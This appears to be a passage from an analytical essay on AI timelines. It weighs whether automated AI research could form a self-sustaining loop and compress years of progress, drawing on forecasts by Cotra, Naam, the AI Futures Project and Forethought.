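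Naam's argument counts against the short intervals. In the economists' model, a loop below the threshold wouldn't double the pace again without more people or chips, and even Cotra's estimate puts the loop below the threshold, at less than 15% uplift per point. Her extrapolation therefore requires each index point to add more uplift than it has so far, or algorithms to respond better to research than the economists assume. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, finds that the uplift from each point must have been increasing recently. If that continues, the loop could pass the threshold, so Naam's argument makes Cotra's schedule doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

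The time each trip around the loop takes is a further obstacle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this generation time rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no such date, such as when the pace keeps doubling every six months. On Cotra's schedule, the fourth doubling takes about three weeks and the fifth about 11 days. Within that time, a company would have to find improvements, train a model with them and use it in the next round. Some improvements, such as better tools for agents, need no new training run, but experiments still take time to run on chips.

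The schedule could break down at that point and still have produced enormous change, since its first three doublings would deliver three years of progress at the old pace in ten and a half months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, published in 2025, gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates cover only software improvements, so growing compute would add to the progress.

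Very fast progress doesn't require a self-sustaining loop either. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automated research would speed up AI software if the loop were too weak to sustain itself but compute kept growing. Lifland and colleagues also extend the recent trend in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still find that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive by the end of 2027. This estimate also relies on METR's finding. Linch cites extrapolations that treat the doubling as a one-time jump and reach superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. If those extrapolations are right, a loop as weak as Naam describes would delay superhuman AI by a year or two compared with Cotra's schedule.
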